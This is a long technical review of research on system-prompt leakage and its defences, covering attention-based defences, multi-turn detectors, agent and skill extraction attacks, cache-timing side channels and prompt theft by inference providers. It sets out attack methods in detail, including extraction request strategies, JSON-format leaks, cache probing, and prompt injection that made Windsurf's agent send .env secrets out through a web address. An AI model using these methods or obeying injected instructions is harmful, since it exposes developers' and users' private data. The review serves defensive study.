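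So the derivation shows how drift could arise, but these averages explain only a modest shift, not the cases in which the defensive instruction received almost no attention. A few tokens with very high scores could explain those cases, since softmax gives such tokens far more weight than an average shows.

### Does drift cause the leaks?

The paper describes attention drift as a "root cause" of leaks in some places and as "closely associated" with them in others. The comparison of successful and failed attacks supports only an association. A model might pay more attention to the instruction containing the refusal because it is already about to refuse. The attacker's wording could also affect both the attention and the refusal.

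The main measurements average the attention in the model's last layer, but information from the defensive instruction can reach the response through earlier layers. A low ratio in the last layer therefore doesn't prove that the instruction had no influence.

AREA provides better evidence because it changes the model's attention and then measures leakage. Removing the part of AREA's training that targets attention increased leaks. This suggests attention has some causal role, but the trained vectors can affect the model in other ways too. A more direct test would be to change only the attention weights during an attack and see whether the model refuses.

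### AREA: strengthening the instruction

AREA (Attention Re-Anchoring) leaves the system prompt unchanged, adds a defensive instruction, and places a soft prompt of eight trained vectors between that instruction and the user's message. The instruction includes a fixed refusal, such as "Sorry, bro! Not possible." The model's parameters don't change.

Training adjusts the eight vectors to reduce a weighted sum of three losses:

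L = L_attention + 0.5 L_refusal + L_usability

The attention loss is −log(A_def / A_usr), where A_usr is the average attention on the tokens of the user's message. If those tokens receive four times as much attention as the defensive tokens, the loss is log 4, or about 1.39. It is zero when the two receive equal attention and negative when the defensive tokens receive more. The researchers calculate this loss on ordinary questions so that the effect doesn't depend on the wording of particular attacks.

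The refusal loss falls as the model becomes more likely to answer an attack with the set refusal. The usability loss penalises changes in the model's answers to ordinary questions, measured by comparing token probabilities with and without the defence. Training used only 200 TruthfulQA questions and 20 attack queries.

The table gives AREA's results on LeakBench. The overall score combines protection and usability in a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low:

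| Model | Leakage | Similarity | Usefulness | Consistency | Overall score | Best rival's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.57 | 0.41 | 6.53 | 6.31 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.40 | 0.13 | 7.13 | 6.87 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.06 | 0.39 | 6.27 | 6.59 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

The methods compared with AREA in the last column are an ordinary defensive instruction, PromptObfuscation and SysVec, though PromptObfuscation didn't work with Mistral. AREA's average usability was 33% to 45% higher than that of the two vector methods, but they leaked slightly less in most comparisons. On Llama 3.1, leakage was 1.40 with AREA and 6.14 with an ordinary instruction, but AREA's usability scores were each about half a point lower. The overall score weights protection and usability equally, so a developer who cares much more about secrecy might still choose SysVec.

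The researchers also removed each loss in turn. Without the refusal loss, the model tended to explain its refusals in ways that hinted at the prompt. Without the attention loss, it sometimes refused and then complied later in the same response. Removing the usability loss made its answers incoherent. Eight random vectors gave almost no protection, so the benefit came from the training.

Training AREA took about nine minutes per system prompt on one high-end graphics processor, compared with 31 to 39 minutes for PromptObfuscation and 12 to 30 for SysVec. The paper supports this with a proof that a soft prompt replacing the text needs enough capacity to distinguish all possible prompts. That requirement is easy to meet, because a single vector of 4,096 numbers, each with ten distinguishable values, could represent 10⁴⁰⁹⁶ prompts. A simpler explanation is that AREA doesn't have to relearn what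 the system prompt already says.

### Tests on agents and against determined attackers

To test AREA in more realistic conditions, the researchers built three agents with Qwen3-30B, an open model from 2025. One played a character, one followed a long list of complicated rules, and one looked up information in a collection of documents. The first two used system prompts from public GPTs. The researchers tested their own copies, not live commercial services.

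AREA reduced leakage over several turns of conversation and kept all three agents working about as well as they did without a defence. PromptObfuscation also reduced leakage, but it preserved only the character and interfered with the rules and document searches. The software for building the agents couldn't accept soft prompts, so the researchers converted both defences to ordinary tokens. This put PromptObfuscation at a disadvantage, since Pape and colleagues had already found its token version inferior.

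The researchers also tested AREA against attacks designed with knowledge of how it works. Some messages resembled the defensive instruction. Others buried the request under a long, harmless text, asked for the prompt in code, or told the model not to use its set refusal. All four kinds of attack scored between 6 and 8 for leakage without a defence and below 1.4 with AREA.

Attackers did better with more attempts. In another test, GPT-4.1 revised the attacks based on the responses over 100 rounds of five messages each. When the researchers used the real system prompt to select the most revealing responses, the similarity between those responses and the prompt reached about 0.67. An ordinary defensive instruction had scored 0.68 on the same model in the main benchmark. Most of these leaks were paraphrases, so the stricter leakage score stayed moderate.

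A real attacker couldn't select responses this way without already having the prompt, but might get part of the same benefit by comparing responses and keeping the details that recur, as Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito did in 2023. Giving less weight to usability in training made AREA more resistant. The researchers describe it as a mitigation, not a complete solution.

### Looking for patterns across messages

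Another defence is to detect the attack before it reaches the model. Detectors built for prompt injection aren't well suited to this. One of them, DataSentinel, caught only 38.3% of LeakBench's attacks, many of which politely ask the model to repeat earlier text and don't try to override anything.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) presents AdvGuard, a detector that also looks for patterns across a user's messages. An attacker who keeps rewording a failed request creates a pattern of similar messages, even if each one looks harmless.

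AdvGuard first uses a small classifier to block messages that are suspicious on their own. It then links each remaining message to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough, and adds up the similarities within each linked group. A chain of thirty messages with similarities of 0.8 would score 29 × 0.8 = 23.2, whereas three loosely related follow-up questions might score little more than 1. A statistical test flags groups with unusually high scores. Someone repeatedly editing an essay can also produce a high score, so a neural network then examines how the messages in each flagged group are connected.

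In tests that mixed attacks with ordinary questions, AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of attack messages and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of ordinary ones. But the paper's combined F1 scores look too high. It describes a mix of nine ordinary messages per attack. With 3.4% false alarms and nearly every attack caught, that mix gives an F1 score of about 87%, but the paper reports 98%. Attacks are probably rarer in real use. If they made up one message in 1,000, a detector with that false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 34 ordinary messages for each attack it caught.

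Nayan and colleagues also ran two adaptive attacks, PLeak and LeakAgent, against four small open models. Without a defence, the attacks recovered the exact prompt 73% to 95% of the time. AdvGuard reduced this to 1% or less. PromptKeeper did about as well, but it needs the model's token probabilities, whereas AdvGuard needs only the users' messages. AdvGuard delayed each message by 33 milliseconds on average.

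AdvGuard's main weakness is that it analyzes linked messages only after a group reaches 30 messages. Many of the GPTs in earlier studies revealed their prompts after a single request, so much depends on the initial classifier. That classifier caught at least 95% of attacks in one set of tests but only 69% in another, which used conversations. An attacker could also spread messages across several accounts, which AdvGuard doesn't try to link. It also doesn't inspect instructions that arrive through documents or tools.

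### Who can use these defences

The strongest defences require access that most developers of hosted applications don't have:

| Defence | What it needs | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | The text of the system prompt | Any developer |
| AdvGuard | Users' messages, grouped by session | The platform, or a developer who runs the application's server |
| PromptKeeper | Token probabilities and control over responses | Whoever runs the model |
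| PromptObfuscation and AREA | The model's internals for training, and a way to insert vectors | Whoever runs the model |
| SysVec | Access to a middle layer during every response | Whoever runs the model |

Someone who builds a chatbot on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models can't insert vectors into them, so only the vendor could offer these defences. A company that runs an open model on its own servers could use any of them. In the more recent *ProxyPrompt*, Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues also replace the original prompt, using an optimised substitute.

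### What small models can show about frontier models

Most of these results come from models with seven or eight billion parameters released in 2023 or 2024, so they are weak evidence about how often the best models of late 2026 leak. Larger models follow complicated instructions better, and their developers train them to give system prompts priority over users' messages. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* argues that models still apply this priority imperfectly, and its results from November suggest that leaks are still common.

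The underlying problem probably carries over to current leading models. They still need to repeat text from their context, and softmax would amplify differences between attention scores in a large model just as it does in a small one. But nobody outside the company that runs a closed model can measure its attention drift, so how much drift matters in those models is unknown.

AREA has the best evidence of working on larger models. The researchers tested it on four more open models, from Qwen3-4B to Qwen2.5-72B, including Llama 3.3 70B, and it had the best overall score on all of them. Its usability improved with model size, probably because larger models are better at following the defensive instruction and the original prompt together. So a frontier developer could plausibly use AREA successfully, though frontier applications often have much longer prompts and more tools than the ones tested.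 Those prompts would be especially difficult for PromptObfuscation and SysVec, which already lost rules from the prompts of simpler applications.

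## Agents: extraction of instructions, tool definitions and skills

An agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as searching files, running code or updating a customer's record, as well as writing text. Developers have to describe these actions to the model, and they often add documents and detailed procedures, so an outsider can take more from an agent than from a simple chatbot. Research from 2026 found that agents often reveal this material, although some of the extracted prompts may be made up. A leak can also help with later attacks, but in two security flaws that researchers cite as examples, what the software let an attacker do was a bigger problem than the leak.

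### What an agent adds to a chatbot

An insurance company's support agent, for example, has a system prompt that sets out its role and usually contains tool definitions. Each definition gives a tool's name, its purpose and the details needed to use it. One tool might look up a claim by its number. The agent's workflow might require it to confirm that a policy is active before opening a claim. The agent's software also retrieves documents that seem relevant, such as the staff procedure for disputed claims, and adds them to the model's context.

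The agent may also have skills. A skill's main file, SKILL.md, contains a name, a short description and full instructions for one kind of task, and sometimes comes with templates and scripts. The agent normally sees only the names and descriptions, and loads the rest of a skill when a task matches. A thief therefore has to get the agent to open the skill before the model can repeat its full instructions.

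*Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 90,368 skills in the public directory skills.sh at the end of March. The paid market is much smaller. One shop, Claw Mart, reports over 2,000 listings and over $100,000 in earnings for creators, an average of roughly $50 a listing. Buyers there get the skill file, so extraction matters mainly when a company keeps the skill on its own servers and sells only its use.

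### Just Ask: an agent that questions other models

*Just Ask* first reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, disclosed its system prompt when asked for it. The paper then introduces JustAsk, an attack in which a coding agent questions another model and adapts to its responses. Half of the attack's 28 strategies use a single message, for example by presenting the request as documentation work. The other half start with something harmless and lead up to the request over several messages.

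JustAsk chooses the strategy with the highest value of

UCB = r + √2 × √(ln N / n)

where r is the strategy's success rate so far, n is the number of times JustAsk has tried it, and N is the total number of attempts. Suppose that JustAsk has made ten attempts. It used one strategy eight times and succeeded half the time, which gives 0.5 + 0.76 = 1.26. It used another twice and failed both times, which gives 0 + 1.52 = 1.52. JustAsk would choose the second strategy because two failures are weak evidence that it doesn't work.

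In January 2026, the researchers ran JustAsk on 41 models through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. They report success on all 41, and 33 needed only one request that asked the model to reflect on its own rules. The 12 models with private weights took an average of 4.8 messages, compared with 2.4 for the 23 open models.

The researchers didn't have most of the original prompts, so they defined success by consistency. They measured how similar the responses were when they repeated a strategy and when they changed it, then averaged the two scores. An average of 0.7 or higher counted as a success. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.846 and 0.809, for an average of 0.828. With a threshold of 0.85, only 19 of the 41 models would have counted as successes.

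The 100% success rate is less impressive because the researchers classified 68% of the extracted texts as containing only the model's identity and general guidelines, such as to be helpful and avoid harm. Another 29% had detailed rules, and only one model, xAI's Grok, output its prompt word for word. Some of the models may not have had a hidden prompt, because a developer who uses a model through a service like OpenRouter normally supplies the system prompt.

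### How a model invents a prompt, and how to check

A model can write a convincing system prompt whether or not it has one. Its training data probably includes leaked prompts and conversations with other chatbots, so it can produce typical instructions for an assistant. In the JustAsk tests, 11 of the 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI, but all 11 passed the consistency test. Six of them never named the right developer. The researchers attribute these errors to training on other models' outputs.

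Similarity between responses is also weak evidence of extraction when the responses are general. The researchers illustrate a successful extraction with two responses that both describe a helpful, honest assistant that refuses illegal requests. Their similarity is 0.891, but almost any chatbot could have produced either one. A high score therefore needs a baseline, since even a model with no system prompt gave responses fairly similar to the real prompts in the PromptKeeper tests. A better test would measure whether the extracted text is closer to the other extractions than to what the same model writes without the application.

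The strongest check on an extracted prompt is to compare it with the original, which is sometimes public. JustAsk's version of Grok's prompt had a similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI had published. Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI are open-source coding agents, so their prompts are public too. JustAsk scored 0.87 on Gemini CLI and 0.67 on Codex CLI. It can clearly recover real instructions, but how much it recovers varies.

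When the original prompt isn't available for comparison, specific details are the most useful evidence that an extracted prompt is genuine. An attacker who extracts the name of an unusual tool can try to make the agent use it, and the result helps show whether the tool exists. A generic instruction, such as one to be polite, can't be tested this way. The developer can also confirm a prompt, as some did for the survey of 1,200 applications.

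### ExtraHerO: recovering long prompts part by part

JustAsk relies on text replies, but some agents show the user only their actions. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* introduces ExtraHerO, an attack designed for such agents and for long prompts. It starts with a template with sections such as the agent's role, tools and order of work. It makes a rough draft of the whole prompt, then works on one section at a time. A model compares each response with the template and suggests what is still missing, and another model writes the next request. ExtraHerO includes each recovered section in later requests, which makes them look like a continuation of something the agent has already disclosed.

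ExtraHerO also checks whether the model is inventing text. After each round, it divides the number of new words in the draft by the number of different words already there. If a draft with 200 different words gains 10, the ratio is 0.05. The attack stops when the ratio stays below 0.15 for several rounds and the suggestions hardly change. If the suggestions hardly change but the draft gains 60 words, the ratio is 0.30 and the attack restarts from a different angle, because the model is probably making things up. A real section extracted all at once could produce the same pattern, so the rule may sometimes interrupt a working attack.

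*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* reports tests on GPT-4o with 150 chatbot prompts, ranging from about 100 tokens to over 4,000. The researchers had a model list the important terms in each prompt, such as tool names and restrictions, and counted how many each attack recovered. The best attack, ExtraHerO, recovered 31% of the terms on average, compared with 20% for the next best.

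They prefer this measure because a text with the wrong meaning can still score high on word overlap. In their example, the original tells an agent to read a user's calendar and summarise upcoming meetings. A version that tells the agent to refuse scores 84% on one overlap measure, while a reworded version with the same meaning as the original scores 27%.

But counting recovered terms doesn't penalise additions. One of the prompts was for a warehouse bot with tools for checking stock, reordering it and predicting demand. ExtraHerO recovered every listed term, including the rule for when to reorder, and scored 100%. It also added duties that weren't in the original, such as quality control and regulatory compliance, which a thief couldn't easily tell from the real ones.

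The researchers also attacked six agents that operate a phone, browser or computer by reading the screen. They put the request on a web page as visible text, and the agent typed its answer into the page. ExtraHerO recovered between 4% and 77% of the important terms, while the other attacks mostly recovered none. Each agent has its own system prompt, so each result comes from a single prompt.

In a chatbot test, a defensive instruction reduced ExtraHerO's recovery of terms from 50% to 15%, but the scores of the two inference attacks, PRSA and output2prompt, rose slightly.

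### Stealing a skill

Wang and colleagues tested whether the same kinds of request could extract a skill. They wrote ten basic requests and made 12 versions of each, giving 120. Some versions added a cover story, such as a lesson or a role for the model to play. Others included examples of compliance or asked the model to work through the task step by step. They sent each request up to three times to OpenCode, a coding agent, and scored the most revealing response.

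They installed ten popular skills and tried to extract one called find-skills. The table gives the share of requests that produced a complete copy of its file:

| Model running the agent | Plain request | Step-by-step request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 80% |
| Average | 48% | 72% |

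Each per-model percentage comes from only ten requests. Most of the increase in the average comes from DeepSeek and Claude, so the step-by-step version isn't better for every model.

A skill can leak almost entirely even when the rate of exact copies is low. When Wang and colleagues attacked OpenAI's Codex, they got no exact copies because of differences in how Codex encoded the text, but the text they extracted with plain requests had a 99.7% word overlap with the original.

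However, find-skills is a public skill, and nothing in the main test told the agent to keep it secret. Anyone who installs a skill on their own computer can open the file. The 48% therefore measures how readily these models repeat an unprotected skill, and extraction would probably succeed less often if a company tried to hide its skill. Wang and colleagues also extracted the skill through the ChatGPT and Claude websites, which is closer to the commercial threat, but they present this only as a case study.

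### Defences for skills

Wang and colleagues tried defences before, during and after the model's response. Before the response, a language model checked whether the request was an attempt to extract a skill. It caught all 120 attacks, but its instructions described the kinds of attack in the test. It flagged none of 120 ordinary requests, though with a sample of that size the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2.5%.

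Another defense adds instructions to the skill to influence the response itself. A simple instruction at the beginning reduced exact copies from 48% to 18% for plain requests. Repeating it at the end did no better, with 22% exact copies. A more detailed instruction, SkillGuard-5, defined what the agent must protect, treated translations and detailed summaries as leaks, and listed what the agent could still do, such as describe the skill's public purpose. It eliminated exact copies, but the responses still revealed some of the skill's content in other words.

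The last defence, LAN, filtered the finished response. A judge model scored how much of the skill the response revealed, from 0 to 1, and a separate calculation measured matching words. LAN blocked a response if the judge's score reached 0.60 or the word match reached 0.80. For plain requests, it reduced the average leakage score from 0.91 to 0.05, with no exact copies and no false alarms on ordinary answers.

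Wang and colleagues then asked for the skill in Chinese or in different words. They report that LAN let nearly all of the responses through and blame its thresholds. But the judge gave the translations average scores of at least 0.91, so under LAN's own rule it should have blocked most of them. The results table also shows an exact-copy filter blocking nearly everything, although the responses contained almost no exact copies. The two columns may be swapped, since it would make more sense if LAN had worked well and the exact-copy filter had failed.

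### Quarkslab's case for filtering outputs

The security company Quarkslab found a similar weakness in a real support assistant that it tested for a customer. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes over 200 attempts. The first 129 asked the assistant about itself in various ways, and all failed. The testers then stopped asking about the assistant and told it to answer in JSON, a format for labelled data. The first such attempt failed, but the next produced a leak.

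The assistant never revealed its system prompt, but it revealed the names of its component agents, its tools and the values it passed to them, the output of its safety classifier, and internal procedures written for support staff.

When an agent looks up a claim, the tool returns a record with many labelled fields, and the model normally picks out what the customer needs and puts it in a sentence. A request for raw data makes the model more likely to copy the whole record. The assistant's rules were about questions about the assistant itself, and a question about a claim in an unusual format doesn't look like one.

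Quarkslab couldn't publish the customer's data, so El Yadini reproduced the attack on an assistant for a fictional health insurer. The assistant had five agents, four tools and four internal procedures, and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini because the testers didn't know which model the customer used. The reproduction shows how the attack works, but not how often it would succeed elsewhere.

El Yadini argues that filtering the output is the only reliable fix. A rule in the system prompt can help the model recognise a suspicious question, but it doesn't check the answer. In the reproduction, the server passed the model's answer to the user unchanged. A filter on the server could block internal field names and labelled data however the user phrased the request.

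The argument for checking answers is strong, but "only" goes too far. A filter that looks for JSON could miss the same information in a paragraph. Removing private fields before a record reaches the model would be safer, since the model can't output data it never receives. A filter is still useful for material that the model needs but the customer shouldn't see, such as the procedure for disputed claims.

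### How much a leaked prompt helps later attacks

Some leaks are harmful by themselves. Anyone who read the travel planner's prompt could use its map key, and anyone who obtains a paid skill can resell it. In other cases, the leaked text is useful mainly for planning another attack.

ExtraHerO's developers tried to measure this with what they call adversarial utility:

Adversarial utility = success rate with the extracted prompt − success rate without it

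Their later attack tried to make the chatbot print a fixed sentence in place of its normal answer. It succeeded 13.3% of the time without an extracted prompt and 76.7% with ExtraHerO's, so the adversarial utility was 63.3 percentage points. These are the results for all the extraction methods:

| Source of the extracted prompt | Important terms recovered | Later attack's success rate |
|---|---|---|
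| None | – | 13.3% |
| output2prompt | 0.3% | 40.7% |
| PRSA | 4.8% | 52.7% |
| T-GPS, which repeatedly revises a guess | 10.4% | 70.7% |
| Direct requests | 16.5% | 54.0% |
| Guessing the opening words | 20.0% | 66.7% |
| ExtraHerO | 30.9% | 76.7% |

The prompts from output2prompt contained almost none of the important terms, but the later attack still did three times as well with them as with no prompt. One likely reason is that the researchers also changed the attack's wording. The version without an extracted prompt told the chatbot to ignore its instructions, while the version with one asked the chatbot to acknowledge receiving the text by replying with the sentence. The second request is more natural and might have worked better with any text attached. Testing the second wording with an unrelated prompt would separate the two effects.

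A leaked tool definition can help an attacker more directly. On BrowserUse, an agent that operates a web browser, the prompt extracted by ExtraHerO made the standard follow-up attack less successful. But it also revealed a tool for opening a new tab, and the researchers used that tool to send the agent to a page of their choice.

### EmailGPT: one flaw with two results

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* cites two published security flaws as evidence that prompt leaks can lead to more serious attacks. One is CVE-2024-5184, which affected EmailGPT, a browser extension that helped people write emails in Gmail using OpenAI's models. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue.)

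Alshehri (2024), in *CyRC Vulnerability Advisory*, explains that anyone with access to the service could take control of it with prompt injection and make it reveal its system prompt or carry out unrelated requests. The advisory lists the possible results as loss of intellectual property, denial of service, and financial loss, since the developers paid OpenAI for each request. The developers didn't respond to three messages over about two months, and Alshehri's employer, Black Duck, recommended removing the software immediately.

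The leaked prompt didn't cause the financial loss, because an attacker could have sent thousands of expensive requests without seeing it. Limiting each user's requests would have reduced the loss but not prevented the leak. The flaw's severity score of 6.5 out of 10 reflects only the loss of confidential information, not denial of service.

### Windsurf: a prompt that showed where to look

The other example is Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent. Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf* describes first reading the agent's system prompt to see which tools an attacker might misuse. One tool could read web pages without the user's approval.

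A tool that only reads web pages can still send information out. To open a page, the agent sends the page's address to the website, and that address can contain other text. OpenAI explains that websites commonly record the addresses visitors request, so an attacker who gets an agent to add private data to an address can read that data in the website's records.

The researcher put instructions in a source code file. When a developer asked Windsurf to analyse the file, the agent followed the instructions, opened the project's .env file, where developers often keep passwords and access keys, and sent its contents out in a web address. The leaked prompt had helped the researcher find the right tool. This supports the claim in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* that a leak can help an attacker, but the stolen passwords came from the developer's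 computer, not the prompt.

Windsurf's weak permissions mattered more than the exposure of its prompt. Even without the prompt, an attacker could have discovered the page-reading tool by installing Windsurf and asking it to open a website. The researcher also found a second route that didn't use this tool and sent data out through the address of an image. If Windsurf had asked before opening unfamiliar pages, the developer would have had a chance to stop the theft, even if the prompt had been public.

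Other companies found related problems later in 2025. Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* (2025) describes an attack that injected a prompt through a file's name and sent information out with the same page-reading tool. HiddenLayer's *Data Exfiltration from Tool-Assisted Setup* (2025) describes a theft that worked even when the user had turned off automatic execution. Neither report mentions using a leaked system prompt.

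Embrace The Red and Tenable both recommended asking for the user's approval. Windsurf, which Cognition renamed Devin Desktop in June 2026, now has approval settings for reading web pages. Users can choose to allow all requests, which would remove much of the protection. But according to Cognition's documentation, users must approve every page if an administrator turns off web search.

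## Shared caches and intermediaries: prompts exposed by the hosting service

The attacks described so far use what an application shows its users. But the system prompt and the user's input also pass through the computers that run the model, and often through other companies' systems on the way. If a service shares stored calculations between customers, its response times can reveal that someone has recently used a particular text. A company on the route, or an intruder in its systems, can read the whole request.

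### Why a repeated opening is faster

Before a model answers, it processes the prompt. For each token, it calculates a key, which is the vector k in the attention formula, and a value, which is a vector holding the information that later tokens take from that token. The model needs these vectors again for every token it writes, so it keeps them in memory in a key-value cache. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Once upon a time". A model that has processed "Once upon a" can keep the results and process only "time" before it continues.

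A service can also reuse the results for other requests. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) explains that a token's key and value depend only on the tokens before it, so two requests that open with the same text have identical keys and values for that opening. The service can therefore process a system prompt once and reuse the results for each new message. The reuse stops at the first difference, so if two prompts differ in their first word, the service can't reuse anything, even if the rest is identical.

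Popular software for running models, such as SGLang and vLLM, can share these results among all customers on a server. Wu and colleagues, who work at a Chinese university and ByteDance, were the first to investigate the security risks of this sharing.

### What the timing reveals

Suppose a service takes 0.10 seconds to handle any request, plus one second for every 10,000 tokens it has to process. An attacker sends a 2,000-token text and measures the time until the answer starts:

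| The attacker's text | Tokens left to process | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has used it recently | 2,000 | 0.30 s |
| Its first half matches another customer's prompt | 1,000 | 0.20 s |
| All of it matches | Almost none | 0.10 s |

The attacker can ignore the answer itself, so a refusal or an output filter makes no difference.

This works best for checking a text the attacker already has. For example, someone who finds a company's system prompt in a public collection could test whether the company still uses it. The wording has to match from the first token, so a functional copy like those PRSA produces would fail the test.

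Recovering an unknown prompt is harder. In principle, the attacker can guess one token, see whether the match gets longer, and move on to the next. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, finding ten tokens this way takes at most a million guesses, compared with 10⁵⁰ for guessing all ten together. But in the example above, one more matching token saves only a tenth of a millisecond, which ordinary network delays would easily hide. Some services also match text only in whole blocks. If a block has 16 tokens and the attacker has ten plausible candidates for each, there are 10¹⁶ combinations to try. The service also stores each guess, so sending it again produces a fast response whether or not it was right.

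To steal a system prompt, an attacker has to send guesses directly to the underlying model, because the application would put its own prompt in front of them. The attack therefore works only if the attacker's account shares a cache with the developer's. An attacker who wants another user's private message can go through the application, since both users' requests then start with the same system prompt. The time saved by a cache match would be too small to notice for a short question but might be noticeable for a long pasted document, so the attacker could test whether someone had recently submitted a particular contract.

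### Auditing a service from outside

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) looks for this effect in commercial services. It includes measurements from repeatedly sending one prompt to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a model that turns text into a vector. In one series of ten responses, two took 0.036 and 0.038 seconds, while the other eight took 0.078 to 0.118 seconds. The vectors in the two fast responses also began with identical numbers, which differed very slightly from those in the slower ones. The service may have produced both fast responses from one stored calculation.

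Most of the ten responses were slow even though the prompt was the same, perhaps because different servers handled them. One fast response is therefore weak evidence, and an auditor needs to compare many. To test whether customers share a cache, the auditor can send a random text from one account, then send it from a second account and check whether the response is faster than responses to texts nobody has sent before. If the responses to five repeated texts were all faster than the responses to five new ones, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 252, or about 0.4%.

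The paper reports its results as p-values of this kind. These were larger, meaning weaker evidence, when the prompt or the matching part of it was shorter. Model size made no clear difference. A chatbot with a three-line system prompt is therefore harder to detect than an agent whose instructions and tool definitions run to thousands of tokens.

### Separate stores, and what they cost

A service can prevent leaks between customers by giving each one a separate store, but this uses more memory and slows some responses. If 500 companies run the same open-source agent with the same 4,000-token prompt, the service has to process and store that prompt 500 times instead of once. At the speed in the example, each company would wait an extra 0.4 seconds for its first response. A company that sends 1,000 requests before its copy expires would hardly notice the delay.

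But the service's customer is usually the developer. Giving each developer a separate store protects their system prompt from other developers, but does not separate the users of a single application. Giving each user a separate store would protect their messages too, but would save less time, because someone who sends five messages and leaves would wait the full time for one of them.

The service could also delay its fast responses to hide which ones used stored results. It would still save computation, but users would lose the extra speed.

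Separation can also fail when a developer reaches the model through a gateway, a company that forwards requests to model providers. If the gateway sends every customer's requests through one account, the provider treats them as a single customer and lets them share a store. Promptfoo, which tests AI applications for security flaws, summarises a study of this problem called *KeyPooling*. The study found that customers reused each other's stored results in five gateway configurations. The researchers had deliberately set these up to pool customers, so the result shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how many commercial gateways have it.

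### Two million prompts with bait in them

A gateway can expose the text of prompts as well as response times. OpenRouter forwards each request to one of many inference providers, the companies that run the models, and the request may pass through other companies first. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), every company on the route can see the entire prompt and response. For a hosted application, that includes the system prompt and the user's private messages. Instructing the model to keep its system prompt secret doesn't help, because a thief at one of these companies can read the prompt without asking the model for it.

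The best evidence that people exploit this comes from the industrial security company Dragos. Its chief research officer, Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, describes sending widely used AI services about two million prompts, each baited with web links and credentials, such as working keys to empty Amazon Web Services accounts. Each link or credential appeared in only one prompt, so anyone who used it must have got it from that prompt, directly or through someone else.

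Between July and November 2026, the bait exposed thefts at three inference providers, none of which had noticed. In the largest theft, the thief took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys (The Hacker News, *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, 2026), and the thief tested some of them within hours. Real customers' requests went through the same systems, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the thieves copied those too.

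The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the thief was copying requests as they arrived. If so, the customers' privacy settings couldn't have protected them, because even the strictest setting, Zero Data Retention, only keeps the provider from routinely storing prompts and responses after processing them. In the other two thefts, some of the stolen requests were marked Zero Data Retention.

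These findings concern whole requests, so they apply to both system prompts and private messages. However, the thieves Dragos caught were looking for credentials. The method was unlikely to catch anyone else, because a competitor who copied a system prompt for its wording would have no reason to try the keys. The study therefore can't measure how often such copying happens.

### Exposure without a break-in

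Some intermediaries read the prompts they handle. On one marketplace, which sends requests to the cheapest seller, people offered models at very low prices and recorded what customers sent. One of them, apparently working from a home in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them.

Developers may not know that their requests go to such sellers. Dragos found that a router, a service like OpenRouter, had forwarded some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The operator says it has stopped. To find hidden intermediaries, Dragos put an image link in each request and recorded which systems opened it. It also sent slightly faulty requests, because each router adds its own wrapping to the error messages it returns. Of about 2,000 routes traced, several hundred included a system that Dragos couldn't identify, according to KBY Technologies'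 *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026).

A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos doesn't name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to its models. It opened the links in about two-thirds of the requests marked as Zero Data Retention or "no data collection". Some of the prompts had gone to American companies that host the lab's models. In one case, 24 days after Dragos sent a prompt, someone posted its link in a workplace chat, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

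Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of that link. Whoever posted it could have done so from a stored copy of the link alone, although Dragos concludes that they were reading a stored copy of the full prompt. On November 24, in response to OpenRouter's report, the Chinese AI company MiniMax said that its security software had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including Zero Data Retention ones, saved them in a log and opened some automatically. MiniMax says it has turned this off on the routes it has confirmed and found no sign that prompts or responses had reached third parties. A saved link reveals little about a developer's instructions, though it can be sensitive if it opens a private document.

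OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's version of one model), some of them as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named its three providers, so the ones OpenRouter removed may not be the ones where Dragos found thefts.

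### Stored samples, transcripts and live servers

Several hosting companies disclosed incidents in November that differed in what the intruder could read. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) concerns prompts that customers sent in June and July. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, explains that the company had saved samples of requests to three models for testing. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential that opened the collection, and someone downloaded the samples. Samples of complete requests could include both system prompts and users' messages.

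The breach at Fireworks AI mainly affected users. It exposed some conversations with the assistant in Notion, a note-taking application, according to *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

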